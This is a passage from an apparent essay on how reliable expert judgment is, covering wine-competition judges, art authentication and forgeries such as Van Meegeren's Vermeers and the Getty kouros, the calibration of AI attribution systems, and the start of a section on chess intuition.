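The art test used market prices, which are a poor measure of artistic merit, so it shows that the method can find hidden information but not that it can find good art. Prelec and colleagues do suggest using the method for panel decisions about scientific or artistic merit. It could help there if a few reviewers see a strength that the others miss and know that the others will miss it. Unlike the other methods, it can therefore overturn some errors shared by most of a panel, but only if somebody has better evidence. If a panel in 1800 had voted on whether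 Caravaggio was a great painter, nearly everyone might have said no and predicted that nearly everyone else would too, and the method would have returned the same answer as the vote.

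## How reliable are expert wine judges?

Wine is well suited to testing whether judges rate consistently, because an organiser can pour the same wine into several glasses without the judges seeing that they match. An item that a judge unknowingly rates more than once is called a blind duplicate. Since the wine is the same, any difference between the ratings reflects a change in the judge's opinion.

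### Three glasses from one bottle

Robert Hodgson ran the best-known test of wine judges' reliability at the California State Fair's wine competition (*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, 2008). From 2005 to 2008, he tested 65 to 70 judges a year, in panels of four. Each panel tasted a flight of 30 glasses in one sitting. The flight included hidden triplicates (three glasses of the same wine from the same bottle). Using a single bottle meant that a judge's scores couldn't differ because one bottle had aged worse than another.

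About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within one medal. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine a Bronze and a Gold. Most judges fell in between.

How bad this is depends on how wide a medal is. State Fair medals have finer grades within them, such as Silver− and Silver+. Suppose three judges each taste three glasses of one wine (the scores are invented):

| Judge | Glass 1 | Glass 2 | Glass 3 | Within one medal? |
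|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silver− | Silver+ | Silver | Yes |
| B | Silver+ | Gold− | Silver+ | No |
| C | Bronze | Silver | Gold | No |

Judge B is steadier than Judge A but fails because B's scores happen to lie next to a medal boundary. The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviews this research in *Is Wine Fake?* (2022) and puts the average gap between two scores for the same wine at about four points, on a scale that usually runs from 80 to 100. Four points is the distance from Silver− to Silver+, so a gap that size changes the medal unless the lower score is the bottom grade of its medal. That means the medal will change about two times in three, and the 10% figure makes the typical judge look worse than a four-point error deserves. Judges like C are harder to excuse, because a swing from Bronze to Gold skips Silver entirely.

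Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. This fits the experience of Pooch Pucilowski, who ran the State Fair competition for 26 years. In *Observations on Wine Judging* (2019), Pucilowski writes that faults are much easier to find than merits, and that giving a Gold is the hardest thing a judge does. But part of the pattern may come from the scale. "No award" covers every wine below Bronze, so a judge can dislike a wine a little at one tasting and a lot at the next without changing the verdict.

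Hodgson also used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a panel's scores among possible sources such as the wines and the judges. The wine was the only significant factor in just 30 of 65 panels. In the other 35, either something else also affected the scores or the wine had no detectable effect.

### Can a competition pick out the good judges?

Inviting back only the most consistent judges of 2005 would not have given the State Fair a more consistent panel in 2006. Among 26 judges tested in both years, consistency in the first year had no relation to consistency in the second (a correlation of −0.01). With so few judges, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4. A few glasses also give only a rough measure of a judge's consistency, which would pull the correlation towards zero even if some judges really were more consistent than others.

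Hodgson and Jing Cao later designed a formal test, described in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013). A judge passes by giving similar awards to identical wines, and the organiser can decide how many neighbouring awards count as similar. The test has to allow for luck. If a judge picks at random from No Award, Bronze, Silver and Gold, the chance that three glasses of the same wine all get the same award is 1 in 16, or about 6%. If neighbouring awards also count as similar, the chance of passing rises to about 34%. Requiring the judge to pass this looser test on four different wines would cut the chance to about 1.4%.

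When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to a major competition, few judges passed. Many who failed had long professional experience, which led Hodgson and Cao to question whether experts can be consistent at all.

Jeffrey Bodington, who has analysed data from the State Fair and other tastings, reaches a milder conclusion. *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017) covers four tastings with blind duplicates. About a third of judges came within one rank of perfect consistency and about two thirds within two ranks, which is closer than chance would produce. The two results are compatible because a judge can do better than guessing and still fail a strict test.

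Bodington's *Rate the Raters* (2021) rated 54 judges by how strongly their scores for 2,811 competition wines correlated with other judges' scores. Most showed a strong positive correlation, but about 10% were indistinguishable from people scoring at random. The test doesn't require judges to score the same wine twice, so a competition can run it on its ordinary scores. But it measures agreement with other judges, so a judge with consistent but unusual taste could look random.

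### Do competitions agree with each other?

A medal from a wine competition is informative only if other good judges would tend to like the wine too. Hodgson tested this on more than 4,000 wines in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (2009). Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won a Gold in at least one, but 84% of those Gold winners also received no award in another.

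The 84% is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances to fail, and even fairly good judges would sometimes turn down a good wine. But random awards could also produce these figures. If every wine entered five competitions, and each competition gave Gold to a random 12% of entries and no award to a random 35%, then 47% of wines would win at least one Gold, and 84% of those winners would get no award in at least one other competition.

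Winning Gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning it at another, so a Gold winner was no more likely than any other entry to win Gold the next time. The best-calibrated estimate of its chance of winning Gold again would be the base rate.

Competitions have different rules. *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) compares the largest competitions. A score of 90 earns a Gold at Mundus Vini in Germany but a Silver at the Decanter World Wine Awards in Britain. Decanter gives medals to 82% of its entries and Mundus Vini to 30%. These differences make medals hard to compare, but they can't explain why Golds at different competitions are independent. If all competitions ranked the wines in the same order and differed only in their cutoffs, a wine that won Gold at a strict competition would also win Gold at a lenient one.

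De Nicolò and Dubois also object that the medal cutoffs mean little, since a wine with 89 points may miss a medal that goes to a wine with 90 even though the difference is within the judges' error. They propose standardising each judge's scores, by subtracting the judge's average and dividing by the spread, and then grouping wines into classes based on statistically significant differences. On data from one competition, this reduced the variation in scores. Standardising removes the effect of harsh and generous judges, but it also gives every jury the same average score, so it would lower the scores of a jury that happened to receive the best wines.

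### Wine compared with other fields

Wine judges are inconsistent outside the State Fair too. Robert Ashton's review *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (2012) found a mean test-retest correlation of 0.50 for wine, compared with 0.70 in clinical psychology and 0.91 in meteorology. By the limit in the previous section, the scores of a judge with a reliability of 0.50 can't correlate more than about 0.71 with any outside measure of quality.

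Wine judges also agree only modestly with one another. In *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (2023), Bodington reports that correlations between pairs of State Fair judges in 2019 were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. *Judging reliability at wine and water competitions* (2022) summarises earlier work as finding that wine judges agree more than chance would predict but less than experts in other fields do. It then examines an international bottled water competition, where the judges agreed, at best, about as well as the judges at some wine competitions, even though water has far less flavour than wine.

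The largest study of individual tasters, *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008), reports more favourable results. It used data from 571 people who took an advanced tasting course in Australia over 15 years, three quarters of them winemakers. The tasters scored wines for overall quality out of 20, with duplicates hidden in large flights. They knew that their performance was being tested but did not know which wines were the duplicates.

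Gawel and Godden measured repeatability in several ways because no single measure is enough. A taster who scores every wine two points higher the second time has a perfect test-retest correlation, yet may put every wine in a different category than the first time. By correlation, two thirds of the tasters were significantly reliable on red wines but only half on whites. Tasters who missed statistical significance may still have some reliability, since a few duplicates can't reveal a weak relationship. Most tasters were consistent when measured by the difference between their two scores. Most also separated the wines well, so their consistency did not come from giving every wine a similar score.

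Tasters may have rated reds more reliably because they could see the wine's colour. The intensity of a red wine's colour tends to go with its flavour, and Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters used it as a cue. If so, some of the extra reliability came from seeing the wine, and the cue would help tasters judge quality only when colour goes with quality.

Combining the scores of three tasters made the ratings of red wines more consistent, though the gain was less clear for whites. Larger panels should be even more consistent. If any two judges' ratings correlate at 0.53, the average of eight judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.90, provided their errors are independent.

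In a competition, judges' errors may not be independent. Bodington notes that the State Fair's forms list each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar next to the space for the rating. If several judges share a prejudice against sweet wines, they can all apply it before they taste anything. Tasting order can also create a shared error, since a crisp wine may seem refreshing to the whole panel if they all taste it after several heavy ones. Some competitions follow International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV) rules, which exclude any score more than seven points from the panel's average. This protects a wine from one erratic judge, but it also makes the panel appear to agree more than it did.

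### Are the tests fair to the judges?

Competition judges may taste up to 150 wines in a day. In *Wine Competitions, Judgings, Medals and Scores* (2019), Pucilowski asks whether anyone can trust the results when 60 judges taste 4,500 wines in four days. If four judges taste each wine, each judge tastes 75 wines a day, before any second round. Palates tire, and wine changes as it warms and takes in air, so the third glass from a bottle may taste slightly different from the first.

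These are good reasons not to apply Hodgson's figures to a critic who tastes six wines in a quiet room. They are weaker as a defence of medals, because tired judges award the medals on bottles.

Another defence is that the wines in a flight are often very similar, which lowers correlations. Suppose a judge's random error has a standard deviation of three points. If the true quality of the wines also has a standard deviation of three points, the judge's test-retest reliability is 9 / (9 + 9), or 0.50. If the wines vary twice as much and the judge's error stays the same, the reliability is 36 / (36 + 9), or 0.80. Some of the difference between wine judges and meteorologists could therefore come from what they are judging. Bodington likewise found that consistency depends on how different the duplicated wine is from the rest of the flight.

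But similarity doesn't explain why a judge would give the same wine a Bronze and a Gold, or why information that has nothing to do with the wine affects ratings. Bodington cites an experiment by Ashton in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told they came from California, and Californian wines lower when told they came from New Jersey.

### The white wine dyed red

If judges grade inconsistently, it could be because they can't taste much. Sceptics often cite an experiment in which tasters described a dyed white wine as a red one. The 54 subjects were undergraduates in the University of Bordeaux's faculty of oenology, the study of wine, according to the original paper, *The Color of Odors* by Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001). A *Guardian* article that Alexander quotes calls them wine experts, and the philosopher Barry Smith, in *Getting More Out of Wine* (2019), calls them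 experts and novices.

Each student first compared a white Bordeaux with a red one. They listed words for the smells, choosing from a supplied list or using their own, and marked which wine had more of each smell. A week later, they used their own lists to compare two glasses of the same white wine, one of them dyed red. The students mostly gave the dyed wine the words they had used for the red.

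The students had to assign every word to one glass or the other, so a student who smelled no cherry in either might have put "cherry" down for the red-looking one because it seemed more plausible. Nobody asked them whether the wine was red or white. The dye may also have been slightly noticeable. When 50 other people tried to pick the odd one out of three glasses without seeing the colour, they were right in 120 of 300 trials. Morrot and colleagues treat this as chance, but guessing would give about 100 correct answers, and would give 120 or more less than 1% of the time. Still, the result suggests that people noticed the dye in only about one trial in ten, which is too rarely to explain the main result.

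Later work supports the effect but makes it look less absurd. In *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red wine?* (2022), Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel had people rate how strong each smell was instead of choosing between glasses. Red-wine smells seemed stronger in the dyed white wine than in the undyed one. But when people smelled the wines from black glasses, which hid the colour, they found some red-wine smells in the white wine too, though weaker. Twistel and colleagues suggest that a red colour directs attention to smells that are really there.

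Expectations can change what even experienced tasters report. The International Wine Challenge's *Fake rosé news* describes a 2019 study in which experienced tasters judged a white wine dyed pink to be more like a rosé than like the undyed white. Smell does still give people some information about a wine. Morrot and colleagues estimate from their own experiments that people can tell red from white by smell alone about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

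### What experts can do

Trained tasters do much better than that at identifying wines. Alexander describes a blind-tasting match between Oxford and Cambridge in which the top scorers named the grape and country of four of the six wines. People who did well on the reds tended to do well on the whites, which suggests a real and consistent skill. Candidates for the Master Sommelier diploma have to identify six wines by grape, year and place of origin. Most fail, but the standard is too strict for guessing to explain those who pass.

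Experts may also be better at judging their own abilities. Smith cites studies in which experts were better than novices at sorting wines into categories and remembering them. Novices were as good as experts at telling wines apart but, unlike the experts, didn't realise they could. This last finding is the closest the wine research comes to calibration, since medals and scores don't come with a stated confidence. It suggests that training might make a judge's confidence more accurate even where it does little for the senses.

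Experts do less well in studies of price, but these studies instead test whether tasters prefer expensive wines or can identify them. Robin Goldstein and colleagues analysed 6,175 blind tastings and found that ordinary drinkers liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. Experts rated a wine about seven points higher out of 100 if it cost ten times as much, though Alexander notes that this was not quite statistically significant. In another study, neither novices nor experts consistently preferred a £400 champagne to an £18 one. The psychologist Richard Wiseman asked 578 members of the public to tell cheap wines from more expensive ones, and they were right 53% of the time for whites and 47% for reds.

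Wiseman's tasters were members of the public, so the result has no bearing on experts. Price is also a poor measure of quality. A bottle can be expensive because it is rare or famous, and a judge who isn't swayed by that in a blind tasting hasn't made a mistake.

Smith defends the experts by separating quality from liking. On this view, casual drinkers report whether they enjoyed a wine, while experts judge how well made it is, which they can get right or wrong. As evidence that quality is not just the opinion of an elite, Smith points to CellarTracker, a website where wine enthusiasts post scores. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.58 with those in Robert Parker's *Wine Advocate* across 9,919 Californian wines, and 0.42 with Jancis Robinson's across 1,099 wines. But the enthusiasts could see the labels, and many had probably read the critics, so some of the agreement may come from reputation,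 which blind tasting is meant to remove.

### Noticing and grading

The evidence suggests that expert tasters are better at noticing what is in a glass than at grading it. Most of the tasters who did well at identifying wines were not the ones whose grades Hodgson tested, so the comparison is imperfect. But there is good reason to expect the same gap within one person. Identifying a wine requires matching it to a type, which can be checked against the label, while grading it also requires deciding how much each of its properties matters.

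Suppose a judge gives a wine 9 out of 10 for fruit and 5 for balance. If fruit counts for 70% of the grade and balance for 30%, the wine gets 7.8. If the weights are reversed, it gets 6.2. A judge who notices the same things in two glasses can grade them differently because another wine in the flight has made balance seem more important. Two judges with identical palates can also disagree because they weigh fruit and balance differently. In Gawel and Godden's study, tasters could weigh the aspects of quality however they liked.

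Judges are more consistent about wines they reject, perhaps partly because a bad enough smell can rule a wine out whatever its other merits. Similarly, an AI reviewer might reject a paper for one serious flaw, such as an error in the main proof. Choosing between two sound papers requires more weighing of their merits, as does choosing between a Silver and a Gold medal for a wine.

Serving judges the same wine twice without telling them can show where their inconsistency comes from, if they record the wine's properties as well as a grade. A judge whose notes on fruit and balance change between glasses is noticing different things, while a judge whose notes stay the same but whose grade changes is weighing the same properties differently. The OIV's scorecard already collects the data this test needs, because judges rate ten separate factors, which add up to a score out of 100.

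Fixed weights would also stop a judge's priorities from drifting during the day. But somebody has to choose the weights, and expertise may not settle the choice. In Smith's account, a crucial part of Robinson's objection to the 2003 Château Pavie was that the wine was not typical of its region. The more weight a scorecard gave to being typical, the further its result would have moved from Parker's high score towards Robinson's low one.

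## Can art experts tell authentic works from forgeries?

Who painted a picture is a matter of fact, even if nobody alive knows the answer, whereas there may be no fact about whether a wine deserves a gold medal. In principle, we could therefore check an art expert's calibration as we would a weather forecaster's, but most attributions never get a definite answer.

What counts as authentic can also be unclear. Rubens ran a large workshop in which assistants often painted much of a picture from his design. *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution* (Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues, 2025) describes a long dispute about whether such works count as his.

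### How connoisseurs work

Connoisseurship is the skill of working out who made something by looking at it. In the late nineteenth century Giovanni Morelli, an Italian critic with medical training, tried to turn it into a method. He argued that copyists concentrate on what everyone looks at, such as the face and the composition, while painters draw ear lobes and fingernails out of habit. So he recommended attributing a portrait by comparing its ears and hands with those in securely documented works. The gallery in Dresden had catalogued a sleeping Venus as a copy after Titian. Morelli reattributed it to Giorgione, and most scholars came to accept that Giorgione painted at least a large part of it.

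Bernard Berenson, the most influential connoisseur of the next generation, started from Morelli's details but relied increasingly on a trained sense of an artist's quality. Anyone can check how an ear is painted, but we can only check a sense of quality by testing the person who has it. Berenson also had a financial interest, because for years the dealer Joseph Duveen paid him a share of the profits on paintings he had attributed.

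Evidence also comes from provenance research and scientific analysis, which the Center for Art Law's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication* (2025) lists alongside connoisseurship. Provenance is a work's history of ownership, and scientific analysis includes dating, X-rays and the identification of pigments. Scientific tests are much better at ruling an artist out than at ruling one in. Vermeer can't have applied a pigment invented in 1930, but a seventeenth-century canvas doesn't prove that he painted on it, since forgers can buy old canvases. *In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?* (Kallir, 2026) makes the same point about Egon Schiele, whose work Kallir catalogues. Owners sometimes submit fake Schieles with long scientific reports, which show at most that the materials are compatible with his.

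### The Supper at Emmaus

In 1937 a lawyer showed a large painting of Christ at Emmaus to Abraham Bredius, a Dutch art historian in his eighties. The lawyer claimed to represent a family estate, according to Essential Vermeer, a website about Vermeer. Bredius had a record of success. ArtBabble's *Van Meegerens Fake Vermeers* recounts that he had once recognised a Vermeer, now owned by the Metropolitan Museum, when it was being auctioned under another painter's name.

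Bredius had no doubts about the new picture either, and in the *Burlington Magazine* he called it Vermeer's masterpiece. A representative of Duveen's firm saw the painting that autumn and cabled New York that it was a fake, but the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam still bought it.

Han van Meegeren had painted it that year on an old canvas, hardening the paint with a synthetic resin so that it would resist solvents as old paint does. He also chose the subject well, because Bredius and others thought the young Vermeer had learned from Italian painting, and this picture took its composition from Caravaggio. Afifi and colleagues observe that art historians usually find a new attribution convincing only if it fits their existing view of the artist's development. A forger who knows that view can therefore paint a work to fit it.

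Van Meegeren, not connoisseurs, exposed the painting as a forgery. The Dutch authorities arrested him in 1945 for selling another "Vermeer" to Hermann Göring, and he confessed to forgery to escape a charge of collaboration. He then painted a further "Vermeer" in front of witnesses. Chemical analysis confirmed the confession. *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) mentions the synthetic resin and synthetic ultramarine as important evidence.

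Bredius's mistake also made later ones easier. Van Meegeren sold several more "Vermeers" that looked more like the *Emmaus* than like any real Vermeer, and experts could now compare them with the *Emmaus*.

### The Getty kouros

*Getty Kouros* (Brodie, 2012) describes how the J. Paul Getty Museum in California came to buy a kouros, an early Greek statue of a standing naked youth. The statue arrived in seven pieces in September 1983. More than thirty experts inspected it, and some had reservations about its style. But a scientific study found that magnesium had leached out of the marble's surface, which seemed possible only over centuries. The museum approved the purchase in January 1985, for $9.5 million.

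Thomas Hoving, a former director of the Metropolitan Museum, saw the statue in the Getty's laboratory. In *Artful Tom, a Memoir*, which Artnet News published, he recalls knowing "in the blink of an eye" that it was a fake.

The statue had come with letters about its earlier owner, but one dated 1952 turned out to have a postal code that did not exist until 1972. In 1990 the scholar Jeffrey Spier found an obviously fake torso that looked related to the kouros. The Getty bought the torso and tried to prove its own statue was a forgery, but couldn't. The two pieces came from different blocks of marble, and only the torso had marks from power tools.

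In 1992 the museum took the kouros to Athens and asked nineteen experts for their views. The papers in the J. Paul Getty Museum's *The Getty Kouros Colloquium* (1993) are unusually useful because the experts wrote down how sure they were:

| Expert | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Georgios Dontas | Fake, with no possibility of doubt | The parts don't form a living whole |
| Jean Marcadé | Has the impression that it is modern | A mixture of styles |
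| John Boardman | Doesn't know | Some genuine kouroi look just as odd |
| Helmut Kyrieleis | Declines to give an opinion | Has seen too few fakes |
| Bernard Holtzmann | Genuine until somebody proves otherwise | Such a skilled forger is improbable |
| Ilse Kleemann | Genuine | The feet follow an Archaic rule |

Dontas and Kleemann contradicted each other, so at least one very confident expert was wrong. The specialists in technique disagreed too. Stelios Triantis thought the surviving tool marks didn't fit Archaic practice, while Peter Rockwell, a carver, found four features of Archaic carving that a modern sculptor would struggle to reproduce.

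Boardman had gone through photographs of authentic kouroi and asked himself how he would react if each one appeared on the market without documents. Several would have seemed suspect to him. Experts need this kind of comparison to know how far to trust their unease, because a feeling that something is wrong is evidence of forgery only if genuine works produce it less often than forgeries do.

Brunilde Ridgway complained that sceptics could treat any stylistic detail as evidence of forgery. If a detail matched a known statue, they said the forger had copied it, and if it matched nothing, they blamed the forger's ignorance.

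Some of the scientific evidence had the same weakness. The surface layer turned out to be mostly calcium oxalate, which both lichens and an acid bath can produce. Radiocarbon dating gave it an age of several thousand years, but gave a similar age for crusts the scientists had just made in the laboratory. But more than 200 attempts to fake the surface failed to reproduce its complexity. That is better evidence for authenticity, though a forger may have known a recipe that the museum didn't try.

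The Getty took the statue off display in 2018. The museum's director, Timothy Potts, said "It's fake" in The New York Times' *Five Must-See Artworks at the Renovated Getty Villa* (2018). Days later, the *Los Angeles Times*, quoted in Looting Matters' *The Getty kouros* (2018), reported that the museum had not definitively determined that the statue was a forgery, but that scholarly opinion now leaned against its authenticity.

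### The Knoedler paintings

In the 1990s, the Knoedler gallery in New York began selling paintings it presented as newly discovered works by Rothko, Pollock, Motherwell and other Abstract Expressionists. A little-known dealer, Glafira Rosales, supplied the paintings and said they came from an anonymous collector. Pei-Shen Qian, a painter living in Queens, had made them.

Ann Freedman, the gallery's director, maintained that she believed in the works, and several scholars and museum people who saw some of them reacted favourably, but a favourable reaction is not a formal attribution. When Domenico and Eleanore De Sole bought a "Rothko" for $8.3 million in 2004, the gallery gave them a list of specialists who had viewed it. Years later, people on the list said in court they had never authenticated the painting. Some of what the buyers took for expert confidence was the gallery's account of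 polite reactions.

A warning came in 2003, when the International Foundation for Art Research, a non-profit body that examines disputed works, declined to accept a Knoedler "Pollock". The gallery refunded the buyer and went on selling paintings from the same source. Pigments eventually provided much of the evidence that exposed the fraud, because another "Pollock" contained a yellow that went on sale only after the artist's death. Rosales pleaded guilty in 2013, and the De Soles settled with the gallery during a trial in 2016.

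### Why famous cases can't give an error rate

Neither these cases nor Hoving's glance can show how often experts are right. Suppose experts have endorsed 1,000 paintings held by museums, 100 of those endorsements are wrong, and scandals have exposed 10 of the errors. The visible error rate would be 1%, but the true rate would be 10%. The 90 undetected fakes are likely to be the best forgeries, so they would also teach us the most about the limits of expertise.

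People remember hunches that come true. More than thirty experts inspected the kouros before the Getty bought it. If each had only a 5% chance of doubting a genuine statue, and they judged independently, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of them doubted it. So when a work later looks fake, someone can nearly always say they knew. To judge that person's eye, we would also need to know which genuine works they took for fakes, and few people report those mistakes.

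A systematic re-examination is better evidence. Afifi and colleagues cite one that the Museum Ludwig in Cologne published in 2020, in which almost half of the Russian and Soviet modernist works examined turned out to be fakes. But forgers have targeted this field heavily, so we can't assume the same rate for museum attributions in general.

The history of Rembrandt's catalogue gives another kind of lower limit. Bredius's 1935 catalogue listed more than 600 paintings, and Horst Gerson cut the number to about 420 in 1969. The Rembrandt Research Project, a team of Dutch scholars that began work in 1968, then re-examined the paintings using archives, X-rays and the dating of wooden panels as well as connoisseurship, and rejected many more. In 2014 Ernst van de Wetering, who led the project's later work, restored about 70 that earlier scholars had doubted or rejected, bringing the total to roughly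 340.

Lists of 600 and 340 paintings must disagree about at least 260, and for each of those, one of the two verdicts is wrong. That makes at least 260 errors in about 1,200 verdicts, or more than one in five. We can use the same reasoning to get a wine judge's minimum error rate from their reversals. Some of the changes between the lists, however, may reflect a stricter view of how much of a picture Rembrandt had to paint himself.

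An expert's accuracy also depends on how many of the works they see are genuine. Kallir's institute receives more than 100 supposed Schieles a year, and about 95% are fakes, forgeries or misattributions. Someone who rejected every submission unseen would be right about 95% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of skill. Better measures are the share of genuine works an expert accepts and the share of the others they wrongly accept. Kallir adds that fear of lawsuits has led many experts to stop giving opinions. They may stay silent even when they are sure, if the owner is rich, whereas a judge using selective prediction abstains when unsure.

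To test this properly, researchers would mix genuine and fake works whose origins are already settled, hide the documents, and ask experts for the probability that each work is genuine. This would be hard to arrange because the specialists already know most of the documented works.

### What controlled tests have found

Psychologists have run an easier version with people who are not authenticators. *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art* (Hawley-Dolan and Winner, 2011) tested whether people can tell abstract art from the work of children and animals. The researchers showed 30 pairs of paintings to 32 art students and 40 psychology students. Each pair had one painting by an Abstract Expressionist and a similar-looking one by a child, an ape, a monkey or an elephant. The students said which they liked more and which was the better work. The first ten pairs had no labels, and the rest had labels such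 as "artist" or "child", which were sometimes correct and sometimes swapped.

The students picked the artist's painting as better roughly 60 to 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They could tell the difference, but only modestly well, comparable to an AUROC of about 0.65. Labels made surprisingly little difference. They had no effect on the art students (Huffington Post, 2011). Correct labels made the other students more likely to call the artist's work better, but reversed labels did not push their choices below chance. Students who chose the artist's painting were also more likely to explain their choice by saying it looked intentional or planned.

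The result is better evidence for the merit of abstract art than for authenticators' ability to spot forgeries. Forgers also plan their pictures, so being able to detect planning doesn't particularly help a viewer identify a fake.

Labels can still change how people respond to a picture, even if they don't reverse its ranking. In *Human cortical activity evoked by the assignment of authenticity when viewing works of art* (2011), Huang, Bridge and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 people as they looked at portraits by Rembrandt and his imitators. The experimenters described each portrait as authentic or a copy, not always truthfully. The "copy" label produced stronger activity in parts of the brain outside the visual areas, regardless of who had painted the portrait, and had no direct effect on the visual areas. This fits the idea that labels affect how people interpret a picture more than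 how they see it. It would be more useful, though, to know how much a label changes an expert's stated probability that a work is authentic, which brain activity doesn't show.

### Two AI systems and one Madonna

The de Brécy Tondo is a round painting of the Virgin and Child that closely resembles part of Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. In early 2023 researchers at the universities of Bradford and Nottingham announced that they had found a 97% similarity between the two Madonnas using a facial-recognition system, and that the Tondo was probably by Raphael. Later that year Art Recognition, a Swiss company, ran its own system and got an 85% probability that the painting was not by Raphael.

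The two numbers measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The 97% measures how alike two faces are, and a good copy of the *Sistine Madonna* would have a very similar face. The score could help identify the painter only if Raphael's own repetitions scored higher than other people's copies, and training a system to recognise faces gives no reason to expect that they would. Art Recognition makes much the same criticism in *Raphael*, its account of the case, though it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

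The 85% is at least about authorship. Art Recognition trained its model on more than 100 images, including genuine Raphaels and imitations, and the figure expresses how closely the Tondo resembled one group or the other. But the company's account includes no check that about 85 in 100 paintings with that score were by someone other than Raphael, so we can't treat the figure as a calibrated probability.

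Even a model that passed the check on its own test images could be badly wrong about paintings that owners send in. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine}\mid \text{score})}{P(\text{fake}\mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{score}\mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{score}\mid \text{fake})} \times \frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{fake})}$$

To interpret the percentage on the certificate, a buyer needs to know the base rate, meaning the share of submitted works that are genuine. Suppose half the test images are genuine, and 85% of the images with a certain score are genuine. That score is then 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, times as likely for a genuine work as for a fake. Among submissions like Kallir's, of which only 5% are genuine, the odds that a work with that score is genuine are 5.7 × 5/95, or about 0.3, which is a probability of 23%. By the same calculation, a score of "85% not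 genuine" would become 99%.

The Bradford group later built a second model that analysed the painting itself instead of the faces. Its results also favoured Raphael. Bradford Council's *Exhibition of painting undoubtedly a Raphael extended* quotes its developer, Hassan Ugail, as concluding that the Tondo and the *Sistine Madonna* are "undoubtedly" by the same artist. Pigment analysis had placed the Tondo in the Renaissance, which fits Raphael but also any other painter of the time.

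The art market has not accepted the attribution to Raphael. *AI Raphael on the block* (Busiakiewicz, 2026) reports that the London auction house Roseberys was offering the Tondo as "After Raphael", with an estimate of £8,000 to £12,000. If a genuine one were worth £10 million, a buyer who saw even a 1% chance of authenticity should be willing to pay around £100,000. Auctioneers often set estimates low to attract bidders, but this one is hard to reconcile with the 97% figure.

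### Newer systems, same problem

A similar dispute concerns *Samson and Delilah*, a Rubens in London's National Gallery. In 2021 Art Recognition scored it as "91% negative". Afifi and colleagues, working for another company, Art Discovery, trained five neural networks on small square tiles cut from paintings by Rubens and his contemporaries. Their system accepted it as a Rubens, with an average score of 0.65.

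That 0.65 isn't a probability of authorship either. The system counts a painting as a Rubens only if its average is above 0.608, a cutoff chosen on a separate set of paintings. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, a painting at 0.55 would be more likely than not to be by Rubens, yet the system would reject it. The system was right about 12 of its 14 test paintings, or roughly 85%. With so few paintings, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%, and calling every painting a Rubens would have got nine right.

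The system also rejected *Head of a Young Man*, which Afifi and colleagues accept as a Rubens. They attribute the rejection to training data with few studies of single heads. The explanation is plausible, but if they set aside the system's score when it conflicts with scholarly opinion, a score that matches scholarly opinion can't add much support for an attribution.

Specialists have disputed several other AI results. In 2025 Art Recognition found that parts of *The Bath of Diana*, long thought to be a copy, could be by Rubens. The Rubens scholar Nils Büttner told The Art Newspaper that a condition report showed the painting was not an original. Kallir describes a similar dispute over two versions of Caravaggio's *The Lute Player*. An AI system reversed the accepted view of both, and the former Metropolitan Museum curator Keith Christiansen disagreed each time. But the broadcaster KQ2 reports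 that Art Recognition gave a disputed Van Gogh in Oslo a 97% chance of being genuine, and that conventional research later reached the same conclusion. That result is encouraging, but it would take many more confirmed cases to show that 97% was a more accurate estimate than 80%.

General-purpose models can fail in a simpler way, by giving mostly the same answer whichever artist is named. Fu and colleagues tested six small models from 2024 and 2025, well behind today's best, on nearly 40,000 paintings. For each painting, they asked once whether it was a real painting by its actual artist and once whether it was by a different artist chosen at random. One model said no to almost everything, and another usually said yes. Either could look excellent on a test that asked only one of the two questions.

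More data would help, but for many artists it doesn't exist. In February 2026, Art Recognition scored two versions of *Saint Francis Receiving the Stigmata*, which museums in Philadelphia and Turin attribute to Jan van Eyck, as 91% and 86% negative (Busiakiewicz 2026, *AI on Van Eyck*). Scholars universally accept fewer than 20 paintings as Van Eyck's, according to a *Guardian* report carried by Hiru News. A developer who trains a model on most of those has only a handful left to test it on, far too few to tell whether about 91% of the paintings it scores as 91% negative are in fact not by Van Eyck.

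The labels on the training images also come from connoisseurs. A model can learn to apply their judgments more consistently than they do, but it will also learn their mistakes. If someone had trained a model in 1938 on the accepted works of Vermeer, the training set would have included the forged *Emmaus*.

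## Why is intuition reliable in chess, and when can it be learned elsewhere?

A chess player finds out within hours who won, while an art expert may never find out whether an attribution was right. Choosing a chess move still takes judgment, because a typical position has about thirty legal moves and no written rule identifies the best one.

Researchers can check this judgment against results. The Elo system turns a player's wins, draws and losses into a rating, and the gap between two ratings gives a forecast. If one player's rating is $d$ points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game (counting a draw as half a point) is

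$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A rating gap of 200 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. Anyone can compare these forecasts with actual results. Researchers can also check single moves with an engine, a program that calculates far ahead and estimates, in pawns, how much each move gains or loses. An engine can mark a move as a mistake even if the player went on to win.

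### What a master sees in five seconds

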